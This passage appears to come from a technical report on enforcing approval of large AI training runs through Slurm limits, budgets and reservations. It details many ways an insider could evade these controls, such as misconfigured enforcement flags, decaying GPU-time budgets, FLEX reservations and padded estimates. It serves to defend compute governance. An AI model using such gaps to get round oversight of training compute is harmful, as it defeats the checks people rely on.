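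Group limits on the ordinary tier can do more damage. An administrator might add `GrpTRES=gres/gpu=6144` to `normal` to keep a quarter of the cluster free for approved runs. This would replace every account's GPU quota for ordinary jobs, raising vision's ceiling from 512 to 6,144. `MaxTRESPerAccount`, a QOS limit that SchedMD introduced in version 16.05 for cases like Stanford's, can restore a ceiling for each account within the tier, but small and large projects all get the same ceiling.

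`LimitFactor` is another way to let an approved run exceed the quota. It multiplies the association's limits for jobs under a QOS. If `large` had a factor of 4 and no `GrpTRES` of its own, each project's ceiling for approved runs would be four times its quota, or 2,048 GPUs for vision and 512 for a project with a quota of 128.

An auditor who reads only the numerical limits could overlook settings like this one. The `Relative` flag, a particularly bad case, makes Slurm treat a QOS's limits as percentages of the cluster, and SchedMD says that values above 100 count as 100%. Adding the flag to `normal` would raise its cap from 256 GPUs to 8,192, although the number in the database would still be 256. Similarly, a `UsageFactor` of zero means that a tier's jobs do not count against account GPU-time budgets.

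### A cap on one job and a cap on the total

The 256-GPU limit in `normal` applies to a single job. Sixteen jobs of 256 GPUs each comply with it and hold 4,096 GPUs, twice as many as the largest approved job. How many of them an insider could run together depends on which jobs a limit adds up:

| Limit on the ordinary tier | What Slurm adds up | How many of the sixteen jobs can run at once |
|---|---|---|
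| `MaxTRESPerJob` of 256 | nothing beyond the single job | all sixteen |
| `MaxTRESPerUser` of 512 | one user's jobs | two per user, so eight users could run all sixteen |
| `MaxTRESPerAccount` of 1,024 | one account's jobs | four per account |
| `GrpTRES` of 2,048 | everyone's jobs | eight |

Only the group limit caps the total across all users. `MaxJobsPerUser`, which limits how many jobs a user can run at once, would restrict each user in much the same way as the limit in the second row. It counts each running task of a job array as a separate job.

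A per-user limit can also fail to cap a person's total use if the company sets it in the wrong place. At KAUST, a Saudi research university, users could choose a normal or priority QOS, and Slurm counted their GPUs separately under each. Wickham (2021), in *Limit TRES per user across the cluster?*, asked for one limit per person. SchedMD's engineer first suggested a group limit on the root account, but that would have capped all users together. He then suggested a group limit on each user, but KAUST's users belonged to several accounts and would have had a separate allowance under each. The solution was a partition QOS attached to every partition, which adds up a user's jobs across all accounts and tiers. `everyone` uses the same arrangement. A user can exceed its limit only through a tier with `OverPartQOS`, so a company should give that flag to very few tiers.

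To guarantee that nobody could assemble more than 256 GPUs without approval, the group limit on ordinary work would have to be 256 for the whole company, which would leave about 97% of the cluster idle unless someone approved its use. A limit of 4,096 would leave plenty of room for ordinary research, but it would also let the insider run all sixteen jobs at once.

Account quotas are a reasonable compromise. If the vision account is capped at 512 GPUs, an insider in that project could combine at most two full-sized ordinary jobs, and only by crowding out all their colleagues, who would probably notice. A more patient insider could stay within the cap and train for longer, since 256 GPUs provide as much GPU time in 240 days as 2,048 do in 30. Unlike a limit on simultaneous use, a budget of GPU time can prevent that.

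### Waiting, refusal and `DenyOnLimit`

By default, most Slurm limits keep a job waiting in the queue rather than reject it. If someone submits a 2,048-GPU job under `normal`, Slurm accepts it and gives it a job number, but the job can't run while the limit stands. A reason code shows which limit it exceeds. A few limits, including those on the number of jobs a user may submit, do cause Slurm to reject a job at submission.

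Making over-limit jobs wait is usually right for sharing a machine, because room appears when other jobs finish, but it is risky as an approval control. If an administrator raised the 256-GPU limit for ten minutes, perhaps to help a colleague, every oversized job in the queue could start.

`DenyOnLimit` makes Slurm reject a job that would break the tier's limits on its own. A job that fits the limits but has no room at the moment still waits. Slurm checks each job against a group limit as if no other job were running, so under `large` it would reject a request for 2,056 GPUs but queue a second request for 2,048. According to the current SchedMD manual, the flag covers minimums as well as maximums. The older QOS guide mentions only maximums, so a site should check whether its version rejects a job below `MinTRESPerJob` or leaves it waiting until someone changes the job.

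AWS Labs, which publishes example projects for Amazon's cloud, tested the flag on a cluster with 16 GPUs. Its interactive tier had a group limit of four GPUs. When a test user requested five through `sbatch`, Slurm rejected the job with "Job violates accounting/QOS policy". A four-GPU job ran normally. But `salloc` sometimes granted five GPUs despite the limit. AWS Labs therefore recommends also setting `MaxTRESPerJob` to the same number, which Slurm enforced for both commands. The `large` tier has both limits for this reason.

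Jobs with several components are another reason to set `DenyOnLimit` on the tier and use Slurm 26.05 or later. According to the notes in SchedMD's *test 126 2*, earlier versions could run such a job even when its components together exceeded the limit, if the tier lacked the flag. Newer versions add up the components separately for each combination of association, QOS and partition.

### When the limits are not in force

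All these commands can succeed without restricting anybody. Slurm enforces database limits only if `AccountingStorageEnforce` tells it to, and by default the setting is empty. AWS Labs found that Slurm then accepts a request over the cap and runs it, with no warning. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* manual lists the options, of which `safe` concerns only GPU-time budgets:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `associations` | Slurm runs a job only if the database has a matching association |
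| `limits` | Slurm enforces the numerical limits |
| `qos` | Slurm requires a QOS that is valid for the user's association |
| `wckeys` | Slurm requires a permitted workload label, which sites use to group jobs across accounts |
| `nosteps` | Slurm stops recording job steps |
| `nojobs` | Slurm stops recording jobs and job steps |
| `all` | Slurm turns on everything except `nosteps` and `nojobs` |

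The `AccountingStorageEnforce` options `limits`, `qos` and `wckeys` each turn on `associations`, but `limits` and `qos` don't turn on each other. In June 2025 an administrator, laddaoui, ran into this problem and described it in *enforce Qos to users* (2025). He had made a QOS limited to one GPU per job the only permitted and default QOS for an account, but users could bypass the limit with `--qos=normal`. His configuration included `associations` and `limits` but not `qos`. Another administrator replied with a setting that included all three, and laddaoui confirmed that it worked.

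On the company's cluster, the same omission would let anyone submit a job with `--qos=large`. Slurm would apply that tier's 2,048-GPU limit to unapproved users, while `sacctmgr` would still show that only the researcher had access. The fault would be easy to miss because users who stayed on their default tier would see the limits working.

A corrected setting may not take effect until slurmctld is restarted. In *QOS time limit tighter than partition limit*, Dickson (2021) had added `qos` to slurm.conf but forgotten to restart slurmctld, so the limit was not in effect even though the command that displays the configuration showed the new value. He considered the misleading display a bug. Submitting an oversized job from an account without access to `large` is a much better check than reading the configuration.

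A different gap affects clusters with more than one model of GPU. A company might require approval only for its newest chips and so limit those by name. SchedMD's example is a limit of one `tesla` GPU per user, written `gres/gpu:tesla=1`. If a user asks for two GPUs without naming a type, Slurm doesn't apply the limit and may allocate two teslas. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and works around it with a job_submit script that rejects any GPU request without a type. The script it supplies searches all four fields where a request can appear. SchedMD also advises tracking the general GPU count as well as the specific types in `AccountingStorageTRES`.

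The approval script in the previous section accepts only `gres/gpu` followed by a number, so it would force every user to make the kind of request that a limit on one GPU type doesn't cover. A company that combined the two would have to either change the script's pattern to require a type, or give the new chips their own partition and limit plain `gres/gpu` there, since that count includes GPUs of every type.

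Jobs can also change tiers after submission. According to SchedMD's change list for version 25.11.5, slurmctld now enforces limits again when someone changes a job's QOS, association or partition, which implies that earlier versions could miss a violation introduced by such a change. Version 25.11.5 came out on 14 April 2026 (Garey, 2026, *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5*). A site on an older version could add `qos` and `partition` to the fields that its submission script freezes.

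The limits survive a database outage. SchedMD's engineer told Matthews that when slurmdbd is down, slurmctld continues with the limits in its memory and saved files. However, he said slurmctld may start with an old limit if an administrator changes the limit while slurmctld is off and slurmdbd then stops before slurmctld returns. It may also need a manual reconfiguration after the database comes back.

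### What access to the tier approves

With the right settings, the tier is a stronger barrier than the script in some respects. Slurm itself measures the job, so the company doesn't have to parse every way of requesting GPUs, and Slurm checks the limits again just before a waiting job starts. Restarts are easy because every job in the researcher's run can use `large` without another decision.

But the administrator has approved a person in an account for a class of jobs. Nothing in the database ties the `large` QOS to a particular model, and the group limit of 2,048 would at most make the researcher choose which model to train first. If several people have access, each can use the QOS for any purpose until someone removes their access.

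A company can narrow this by creating a QOS for each approved run. For approval number 2291, an administrator would enter:

```
sacctmgr add qos run2291
sacctmgr modify qos run2291 set \
    MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=2048 MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=2048 \
    GrpTRES=gres/gpu=2048 GrpJobs=1 MaxWall=2-00:00:00 \
    Flags=DenyOnLimit,OverPartQOS
sacctmgr modify user where name=ines account=vision set qos+=run2291
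```

`GrpJobs=1` lets only one job run under this QOS at a time while others wait. Unlike the script, it lets the researcher queue her next two-day job in advance while preventing her from running two models side by side on one approval. The QOS name also serves as a label shared by all the jobs of a run, which Slurm otherwise lacks, and an administrator can withdraw the QOS without affecting her other work.

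Creating a separate QOS for each approved run adds administrative work. Matthews knew he could make one for every exception his site granted but said he would rather not. A company may have only dozens of large training runs a year, though, and a program could create each QOS when the approvers sign and delete it when the run ends. `sacctmgr` can list past changes to the database, so an auditor could compare new tiers and grants with the company's approvals.

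Even `run2291` limits only how many GPUs the researcher uses and how many jobs she runs at once, not which training code she runs. The approvers also depend on someone with sufficient `sacctmgr` privileges to enter their decision into Slurm. That person can create a tier for a run that nobody approved, because Slurm does not require a second person to confirm the change.

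## GPU-time budgets attached to accounts

The `run2291` tier limits how many GPUs the researcher can hold at once, but she could keep submitting two-day jobs under it for a year. A budget of GPU time limits the total. Suppose the company approves a language model that will need 4,096 GPUs, half the cluster, for 21 days. The run will use 4,096 × 21 × 24 = 2,064,384 GPU-hours, or 123,863,040 GPU-minutes. Because the company's jobs end after two days, the run will need ten two-day jobs, which use 11,796,480 GPU-minutes each, and a one-day job for the remaining 5,898,240.

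### Accounts inside accounts

The company creates an account for the project, `atlas`, inside the research department's account, and adds the researcher to it:

```
sacctmgr add account atlas parent=research
sacctmgr add user ines account=atlas
```

She still belongs to the vision project, so the database now holds this hierarchy:

```
root (the whole cluster)
  company
    research
      vision
        ines
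      atlas
        ines
        omar
```

Every line is an association. When the researcher runs a job under `atlas`, its GPU time counts towards her association there and each association above it. Her association under `vision` has a separate total. She uses the `--account` option in her command to choose which project the job's GPU time counts towards.

A limit whose name starts with `Grp` covers an association and everything below it, so a job has to fit the budgets at every level. If each of the two projects under `research` had enough GPU-minutes for a 21-day run, but `research` itself had only 200 million, too few for both, one project would run out early despite its approval. An account's limits whose names start with `Max` are defaults for its users, and a user's own association can override them, even with looser values.

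SchedMD warns that Slurm doesn't enforce a GPU-time budget on the root association, even though `sacctmgr` may display it. A company-wide budget therefore needs an account just below root, like `company` here. A budget on one user's association is unreliable because an association added later for that user in a particular partition starts with no recorded usage. The project's account is a better place for the budget because it counts usage from all the associations beneath it.

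### Three limits on GPU time

An administrator could give `atlas` these limits:

```
sacctmgr modify account atlas set \
    GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=123863040 \
    GrpTRESRunMins=gres/gpu=11796480 \
    MaxTRESMinsPerJob=gres/gpu=11796480
```

`GrpTRESMins` is the budget itself. It covers the GPU time of all the project's past, present and future jobs.

`GrpTRESRunMins` limits the total GPU time remaining for running jobs. Slurm multiplies each job's GPU count by the time left before its time limit, then adds the results. If the allowance equals 4,096 GPUs for two days, a two-day job on 4,096 GPUs uses all of it when it starts. A day later, half the allowance is free again, and the project could start another 4,096-GPU job for one day. The limit therefore restricts how far ahead a project can commit the cluster, but `GrpTRES` is still needed to cap the number of GPUs in use at once.

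`MaxTRESMinsPerJob` limits the GPU time of a single job. A value that allows 4,096 GPUs for two days also allows 8,192 GPUs for one day or 256 GPUs for 32 days, so job size and duration need separate limits.

`GrpTRESMins` works only with Slurm's multifactor priority plugin, which is the default. A site that has switched to first-come, first-served scheduling can set a budget, but it will have no effect.

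### A job that outlasts the budget

Suppose hardware failures force the run to repeat six hours of training, which uses 1,474,560 GPU-minutes. When the researcher submits the final one-day job, the remaining budget covers only 18 hours of it.

By default Slurm starts the job anyway, because the project hasn't reached its limit yet. It kills the job 18 hours later, along with any other GPU job running under `atlas`, and the run loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

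The `safe` option in `AccountingStorageEnforce` prevents this. With it, according to SchedMD, Slurm starts a job only if the budget covers it to completion, and doesn't kill it later for exceeding a limit. The one-day job would wait until someone raised the budget or the researcher shortened the job to 18 hours. The company's setting becomes:

```
AccountingStorageEnforce=safe,qos
```

`safe` turns on `limits` and `associations` automatically, but the company still has to list `qos`.

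A tier's `UsageFactor` can still cause an overrun. If the factor is 2, Slurm charges two GPU-minutes for each one used, but `safe` doesn't apply the factor unless the tier also has the `UsageFactorSafe` flag. A project with 11,796,480 GPU-minutes left could then start a job for which Slurm charges 23,592,960.

### Why a default budget does not cap the run

With Slurm's default settings, the project could keep using 4,096 GPUs indefinitely without the `atlas` budget ever stopping the run, because the usage that Slurm compares with the budget shrinks over time.

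*GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage* (Gil, 2022) describes a test at CINES, a French national computing centre, where Gil wanted to give each project a fixed number of processor hours. He saw a project's recorded usage fall from 15,805 to 15,729 processor-minutes in half an hour, although nobody was running anything. Bjørn-Helge Mevik of the University of Oslo explained that Slurm uses the same internal variables for budgets and for *fair-share* priority, which moves people down the queue if they have recently used the machine heavily. Fair-share has to discount old usage gradually, so the budget refills.

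The setting that controls the decay is `PriorityDecayHalfLife`, which SchedMD sets to seven days by default. Every five minutes, Slurm multiplies recorded usage by a number slightly below 1, chosen so that usage halves over the half-life. For seven days the number is about 0.99966. Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, quoted SchedMD's formula for the result, where *D* is that number:

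```
usage = current period + D × last period + D² × the one before + ...
```

If a project uses GPUs at a steady rate *r*, its recorded usage rises until each multiplication removes as much as the project has just added. Over a short interval *t*, the project adds *r* × *t*, and decay removes about *t* × ln 2 / *h* of the total, where *h* is the half-life. The two are equal when

```
usage = r × h / ln 2
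```

With a half-life of seven days, *h* / ln 2 is 10.1 days. However long a project runs at a steady rate, Slurm never records more than about ten days' worth of its use:

| GPUs in constant use | Recorded usage levels off at | Share of the `atlas` budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 59.6 million GPU-minutes | 48% |
| 8,192 (the whole cluster) | 119.1 million | 96% |
| 8,517 | 123.9 million | 100% |

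At the end of the approved 21 days, `atlas` would have used its full grant, but Slurm would show only 52.1 million GPU-minutes, or 42% of it. Even if the project used the whole cluster, it would never reach the cap. The `safe` option would help only a little, since the project could keep each job under about nine and a half hours to fit within the remaining 4%.

A shorter half-life makes the budget looser still. In SchedMD's 2025 support ticket *User wise Fairshare configuration*, an engineer suggested a one-day half-life to a site, which would erase 96.9% of an idle user's recorded usage in five days. That may be reasonable for sharing a machine, but under steady use, recorded usage would level off at about 1.4 days' worth. Shortening the half-life to make the queue fairer would also loosen every decaying budget on the cluster, even if nobody edited the budgets themselves.

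### Making a budget run out for good

A site can turn decay off everywhere by setting `PriorityDecayHalfLife` to zero. SchedMD then requires a regular reset, such as monthly or yearly, which returns all recorded usage to zero. With a monthly reset, a run that started on 15 January would get a fresh budget on 1 February, after 17 days, and could continue for another 21 days. Fair-share would also stop giving recent usage more weight than earlier usage in the same period.

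The `NoDecay` flag is more selective because it applies to one QOS. In White (2016), in *Questions regarding resource limits*, SchedMD's engineer explained that a QOS has its own "bucket of usage", separate from the account hierarchy. `NoDecay` keeps that usage from shrinking while fair-share continues as normal for accounts and users. If the approval number for the new run is 2304, an administrator can create:

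```
sacctmgr add qos run2304
sacctmgr modify qos run2304 set \
    GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=123863040 \
    MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=4096 MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=4096 \
    GrpTRES=gres/gpu=4096 GrpJobs=1 MaxWall=2-00:00:00 \
    Flags=DenyOnLimit,OverPartQOS,NoDecay
sacctmgr modify account atlas set qos=run2304 defaultqos=run2304
```

Once the run has used its 123,863,040 GPU-minutes, no further job can run under this QOS until an administrator raises the limit or resets the usage.

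The last command makes `run2304` the only tier that `atlas` passes down to its users. In the CINES discussion, Miguel Oliveira recommended one `NoDecay` QOS per project, as his own site had. Mevik pointed out that a job runs under only one QOS, so if people in the project can choose another tier, Slurm doesn't charge those jobs to the project's budget. Restricting the account to one tier prevents this, but `GrpJobs=1` then stops a small debugging job from running beside the main one. Gil concluded that the method worked but would take away his users' choice of tiers.

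Setting `NoDecay` on the tier doesn't stop usage from decaying on the account, so it doesn't work for a budget set on the account. Smith had used this setup at the University of Nevada, Reno, as he described in *NoDecay on accounts (or on GrpTRESMins in general)* (2020). Another administrator, Yair Yarom, reported that the account's usage still decayed in his own tests, and Smith agreed that he had misread the documentation. Gil's tests also showed that Slurm keeps separate totals for the tier and the account. He limited an account to 4,100 processor-minutes, reset its total to zero, and submitted a job under a tier that had already recorded 4,227. Slurm started the job because the account's own total was zero.

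`scontrol show assoc_mgr` displays these totals with the limit first, or `N` if there is none, followed by the usage in brackets, as Oliveira explained. Gil's tier showed `GrpTRESMins=cpu=N(4227)`, which means it had no limit and a usage of 4,227, though it is easy to misread 4,227 as the limit.

Newer versions of Slurm have a better solution for accounts. SchedMD's current manual describes `TresDecayHalfLife`, which sets a separate half-life for each resource in a budget. A value of zero means that usage never decays:

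```
sacctmgr modify account atlas set TresDecayHalfLife=gres/gpu=0
```

The account's total then includes jobs under every tier, and fair-share keeps its own half-life. A tier's own `GrpTRESMins` would still take precedence over the account's budget. The setting doesn't appear in SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, so SchedMD probably added it in a later version.

A plain number in this setting means seconds, but in `PriorityDecayHalfLife` it means minutes. An administrator who wanted a half-life of 30 days and entered 43,200, the number of minutes in 30 days, would get 12 hours instead.

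Periodic resets can undo all of these arrangements. SchedMD's QOS guide, last modified in 2023, says `NoDecay` protects a QOS from `PriorityUsageResetPeriod`, but the current manual says the reset still clears its usage. The reset also clears usage when `TresDecayHalfLife` is zero. A company with permanent budgets should leave the automatic reset off, which is the default. If it also gives ordinary projects a yearly allowance, an administrator or a script will have to renew those accounts one at a time.

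### Withdrawing and renewing a budget

Approvers who change their minds mid-run can't rely on a lower GPU-time budget to stop the current job. Slurm normally lets running jobs continue when a limit is lowered, but SchedMD's description of the `safe` option implies that, without it, Slurm may kill a running job that exceeds a reduced GPU-time budget. With `safe`, the job continues until its time limit, which could mean two more days on 4,096 GPUs.

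An administrator who tries to take away a project's GPU-time budget by setting `GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=-1` clears the limit instead, so the budget no longer caps the project's GPU use.

Deleting an association is more drastic. According to SchedMD, Slurm immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. For the researcher's place in the project, the command is:

```
sacctmgr delete user where name=ines account=atlas
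```

This leaves her association under `vision` intact, so she could try to continue training there, within that project's limits. Other members of `atlas` could also resume the run from its last saved state. The company would have to delete the `atlas` account to stop the whole project.

A deletion takes effect only once slurmctld receives the change. In the 2019 SchedMD support ticket *"Invalid account or partition", but account and partition are present*, administrator Steve Ford reported that Slurm still treated a user's jobs as valid after his site had deleted the user from the database. He suspected that slurmctld and slurmdbd had lost contact. It is safer to cancel the jobs directly with `scancel`, delete the association, and then submit a small test job to confirm that Slurm rejects it.

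A budget renewal can be hard to notice. An administrator can reset an account's usage with `RawUsage=0`, which gives `atlas` enough GPU time for a second 21-day run while the limit stays at 123,863,040. An auditor therefore has to check the limit and also compare the approved total with the GPU time in Slurm's job records. Since version 25.11, however, administrators have also been able to change the resources recorded for a finished job, and SchedMD warns that the original value is lost.

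Bugs can also distort the totals when jobs restart. SchedMD's *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.3* lists a fix for a bug that removed accounting usage twice for some requeued jobs. A company that relies on limits for a run with many restarts should install such fixes promptly.

### When the database is unreachable

When slurmdbd stops responding, slurmctld keeps enforcing the limits it already holds, even if it restarts during the outage. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, slurmctld saves the limits to local storage when it shuts down and reads them back when it starts. After a restart during an outage, the log contains an error like the one in the title of the SchedMD support ticket *after upgrade we get Association database appears down, reading from state file*. slurmctld needs a working slurmdbd only the first time it starts, because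 it has no saved copy of the limits yet.

This protects the budget, but it also preserves approvals that the company wants to withdraw. `sacctmgr` makes its changes through slurmdbd, so an administrator can't use it to lower a budget or delete an association during an outage. `scancel` still works because it goes to slurmctld, but the researcher could resubmit the job under the old limits. An administrator would have to block her another way, such as by closing the partition or adding a rule to the submission script.

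A long slurmdbd outage also damages the audit trail. slurmctld queues job records until slurmdbd returns, but discards messages once the queue is full. An auditor who added up the run's GPU time from the database would then undercount it.

### What the budget approves

A permanent budget is the only limit discussed so far that an insider can't get around by training more slowly. The 256 GPUs running for 240 days in the previous section use 88,473,600 GPU-minutes, the same as 2,048 GPUs running for 30 days, so a budget below that figure stops both.

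The company still has to give projects some GPU time for everyday work. Suppose each project gets 10 million GPU-minutes a year without approval, enough to run 256 GPUs for 27 days. An insider with access to nine projects could use 90 million by moving the saved state of one training run from account to account. A budget on the `company` account would cap the combined total, but to rule out an unapproved run of 88.5 million GPU-minutes, the company would have to limit all unapproved work to less than that. Everyday research would then get about 2% of the 4.3 billion GPU-minutes the cluster provides each year.

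With a large grant, Slurm deducts the same amount whatever the GPUs train. The researcher could use the `atlas` budget to train the approved model, a different model that needs the same GPU time, or two models that each use 2,048 GPUs for 21 days. Secretly training a different model would use up the GPU time that the approved model needed, and colleagues waiting for the approved model would probably notice. That risk of discovery is a deterrent that a decaying budget doesn't provide.

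The deterrent weakens if she can obtain more GPU time than the approved model needs. A 5% allowance for failures is hard to refuse on a run of this size, and it adds 6,193,152 GPU-minutes, or 256 GPUs for almost 17 days. If she overstated the GPU time needed for the run by half, she could train the approved model on schedule and still have 61.9 million GPU-minutes for another one. The approvers would need someone who could check her estimate against the size of the model, the amount of data and the speed of the chips.

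## A reservation issued for one approved run

The `run2304` budget covers 21 days on 4,096 GPUs but doesn't set the dates, and the researcher's jobs would still queue for nodes like everyone else's. A reservation sets the dates and holds the nodes for her. She has to name it when she submits her jobs, so it looks more like a permit for one run than a tier or a quota does.

### Creating the reservation

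An operator or administrator enters:

```
scontrol create reservation ReservationName=run2304 \
    StartTime=2027-01-11T09:00:00 Duration=21-00:00:00 \
    PartitionName=train NodeCnt=512 \
    Users=ines Accounts=atlas QOS=run2304
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ReservationName` | Gives the name that each job must cite |
| `StartTime`, `Duration` | Set the window, here from 9 a.m. on 11 January to 9 a.m. on 1 February |
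| `PartitionName` | Tells Slurm which partition to take the nodes from |
| `NodeCnt` | Sets the number of nodes, here 512 with eight GPUs each |
| `Users` | Admits only jobs from these people |
| `Accounts` | Admits only jobs charged to these accounts or to accounts below them |
| `QOS` | Admits only jobs under these tiers |

The researcher then adds the name to her usual command:

```
sbatch --reservation=run2304 --account=atlas --qos=run2304 \
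       --partition=train --nodes=512 --gpus-per-node=8 \
       --time=2-00:00:00 train.sh
```

According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, Slurm picks the nodes when someone creates the reservation. While the reservation is active, only its jobs can use those nodes, and they can't use any others. By default, Slurm reserves only nodes whose running jobs will reach their time limits before the reservation starts. The company's jobs end within two days, so a reservation made more than two days ahead should succeed unless other reservations hold too many nodes.

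The reservation doesn't restrict jobs on the other 512 nodes. A colleague with access to a higher tier could start an unapproved 2,048-GPU job there on the same morning. The company still needs low limits on the ordinary tier and a rule that the higher tiers work only inside a reservation.

### Who may use it

Every reservation must name at least one user, group, account, QOS or partition. It can't name both users and groups. A job has to satisfy every field that the reservation uses, so small differences in the command change who gets in:

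| Access fields | Who can use the reservation |
|---|---|
| `Users=ines` | The researcher, under any of her accounts and tiers |
| `Users=ines Accounts=atlas QOS=run2304` | The researcher, for jobs charged to `atlas` under `run2304` |
| `Accounts=research` | Everyone in `research`, including the vision and atlas projects |
| `Accounts=atlas Users=-omar` | Everyone in `atlas` except omar |
| `Users=-omar` | Everyone on the cluster except omar |

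A job runs under only one tier, so the `QOS` field ensures that every job in the reservation counts against the `run2304` budget. SchedMD added this field and the one for partitions in Slurm 25.11. They appear in the release notes as AllowQOS and AllowPartition, but the command accepts `QOS` and `AllowedPartitions`. In older versions, the reservation can check the user and the account but not the tier.

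Withdrawing access is easy to get wrong. SchedMD's `scontrol` manual describes three states for a user: allowed, unspecified and denied. The command `scontrol update ReservationName=run2304 Users-=ines` moves the researcher from allowed to unspecified. Because she was the only person on the list, the reservation no longer restricts users, and both she and omar can use it through `atlas` and `run2304`. Running the command again denies her access, but omar can still use the reservation. To end the approval, an administrator should cancel the jobs and then delete the whole reservation, because Slurm does not allow a reservation to be deleted while a job is running in it.

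Some accounts can use the reservation without approval. Root, the Linux superuser, and SlurmUser, the account that runs slurmctld, have access to every reservation. SchedMD adds that "other privileged users can modify reservations to give themselves access". These users include operators, the middle of Slurm's three privilege levels.

### Tying the large tiers to a reservation

A QOS flag called `RequiresReservation` makes Slurm refuse a job under that tier unless the job names a reservation. An administrator can add it to both of the company's higher tiers, repeating the flags they already have:

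```
sacctmgr modify qos large set \
    Flags=DenyOnLimit,OverPartQOS,RequiresReservation
sacctmgr modify qos run2304 set \
    Flags=DenyOnLimit,OverPartQOS,NoDecay,RequiresReservation
```

People can now keep access to `large` permanently, because they can't use it until someone issues a reservation. Each approval covers particular dates and nodes, and the company doesn't have to remember to remove anyone's access afterwards.

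As SchedMD describes it, the flag requires a job to designate a reservation, but not any particular one. Suppose that in March an operator gives the researcher a one-node reservation for debugging that lists only her name. She could cite it in a job under `run2304`. The job would normally have to fit on that one node, but if the reservation had the `FLEX` flag, the job could also use nodes outside it. In SchedMD's example of `FLEX`, a one-node reservation starts in ten minutes and lasts ten minutes, and a job that asks for two nodes and 30 minutes starts at once. By the same logic, a 512-node job could start from a one-node reservation, limited only by the tier and whatever remained of its budget.

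A user may also be able to detach a job from its reservation after submitting it. NERSC, the main computing centre of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, tells users in its guide *Reservations* to do this for leftover jobs by updating the job with an empty reservation name. SchedMD describes `RequiresReservation` as a condition on submission, so a site should test whether Slurm checks it again when a user detaches a job. The approval script described earlier could prevent the change if the company added `reservation` to its list of frozen fields.

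Setting `ReqResv=YES` on a partition similarly limits it to jobs that designate a reservation. If the company limited ordinary partitions to 32 nodes per job and created one reservation-only partition for larger jobs, forgetting a flag on a new tier would do less harm.

### Restarts and failed nodes

Restarts within the reservation window need no further approval. If a job crashes on the fourth night, Slurm keeps the nodes reserved for the researcher, so her next job can start on them as soon as she submits it. Slurm also considers jobs with a reservation before other jobs in the same partition, regardless of priority.

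However, the reservation window keeps running while the nodes are idle. If a fault stops training for six hours, the run loses six hours of its reservation but none of its GPU-time budget. If a crash destroys six hours of completed training, the researcher needs more GPU time and a longer reservation. The approvers can allow a margin at the start or extend the reservation later by changing its duration. Extending it later lets them see how the run is going before they grant more time.

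When a reserved node fails or an administrator takes it out of service, Slurm replaces it with an idle one by default, but it won't take a node from another reservation. On the company's cluster, the other 512 nodes are usually busy, so a replacement might not be available until someone else's job ends. Until then, the researcher has 511 working nodes for a job that requires 512. Large jobs fail often enough for this to matter.

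The obvious remedy is to reserve spare nodes. HPCMP, the US defence department's supercomputing programme, advises users to reserve at least two more nodes than they need, because its booking system can't detect that a reserved node has failed before the reservation starts. If the company reserved 520 nodes, the tier would still cap the run at 4,096 GPUs, and the limit of one running job would stop the researcher from running another job on the eight spares. Reserving those spares for 21 days would take up 32,256 GPU-hours.

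The `REPLACE_DOWN` flag gives the default behaviour just described. The `REPLACE` flag also swaps out nodes that are busy with the reservation's own jobs, so that the reservation always has idle nodes. In SchedMD's demonstration, a user with a two-node reservation starts two one-node jobs and still has two idle nodes reserved. With `REPLACE`, a 512-node reservation would no longer cap the run at 512 nodes, and only the tier's limits would restrict its size.

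Before version 25.05, slurmctld deleted a reservation if it ever failed to validate the users or groups listed in it. A short outage of the company's staff directory could therefore have made an approved run lose its nodes halfway through. For the approvers, this was a fairly safe failure, since it removed permission from people who had it without giving it to anyone else. It would still have put pressure on the company to drop the reservation rule. Since 25.05, slurmctld has kept the reservation and waited until it could validate the names again.

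### When the window closes

Slurm cancels any job still running in the reservation at 9 a.m. on 1 February, so the training program should save its state shortly before then. According to SchedMD's guide, jobs must fit inside the reservation window, but NERSC lets users request a time limit longer than the reservation and warns that Slurm will kill the job when the reservation ends.

The `ResvOverRun` setting in slurm.conf controls how long a job can keep running after its reservation ends. According to SchedMD, the default is zero minutes and the maximum is 65,533, or about 45 days, unless the site chooses `UNLIMITED`. The setting applies to every reservation on the cluster. With the two-day limit on `run2304`, a high value could let the last job run for up to two more days, which on 4,096 GPUs is another 196,608 GPU-hours. An hour would be enough to save the model's state.

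`FLEX` relaxes far more, letting jobs start before the window, continue after it and spread onto unreserved nodes. Sites use the flag to keep other people off certain nodes without confining the owner to them. On an approved run, the list of permitted people would be almost the only restriction left.

Jobs still waiting when the reservation ends can later run outside it. Slurm removes the reservation from each job and puts the job on hold, but anyone who releases the hold lets it run without the reservation. If the run finished with a fifth of its budget unspent and one more job in the queue, that job could start in February on 512 ordinary nodes, unless Slurm applied `RequiresReservation` to it again. The flag `NO_HOLD_JOBS_AFTER` increases the risk because it lets waiting jobs run without anyone releasing them.

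The company can close this gap with a program that slurmctld runs whenever a reservation ends. Slurm passes the program the reservation's name, so it could cancel every job left under `run2304` and remove the tier from `atlas`. The program doesn't run if somebody deletes a reservation that has already started, so the company should leave out the `USER_DELETE` flag, which lets anyone allowed to use a reservation delete it.

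### Any program may run inside

The reservation in this example fixes the person, project, tier, number of nodes and dates. Like the tier and the budget, it does not control which program runs, so the researcher can submit `train.sh` on the first day and `other.sh` on the twelfth.

The reservation's fixed dates make a second, unapproved model easier to notice than a budget alone would. By default, any user can list the reservations and see who holds the 512 nodes and until when, and the approvers know when the model should be ready. A team could still hide the extra work by padding its estimate for the approved run.

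An auditor should check every reservation on the cluster, not only the one with the approved name. With the `OVERLAP` flag, an operator can create a second reservation on some of the same nodes, under another name and for another person. This is a normal way to give one team member priority for an hour, but it also means that people not listed in `run2304` may be able to use its nodes.

### How CERN and NERSC grant reservations

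Research centres already have people decide on individual reservations, but those people consider quite different factors from the ones an AI company's approvers would have to consider.

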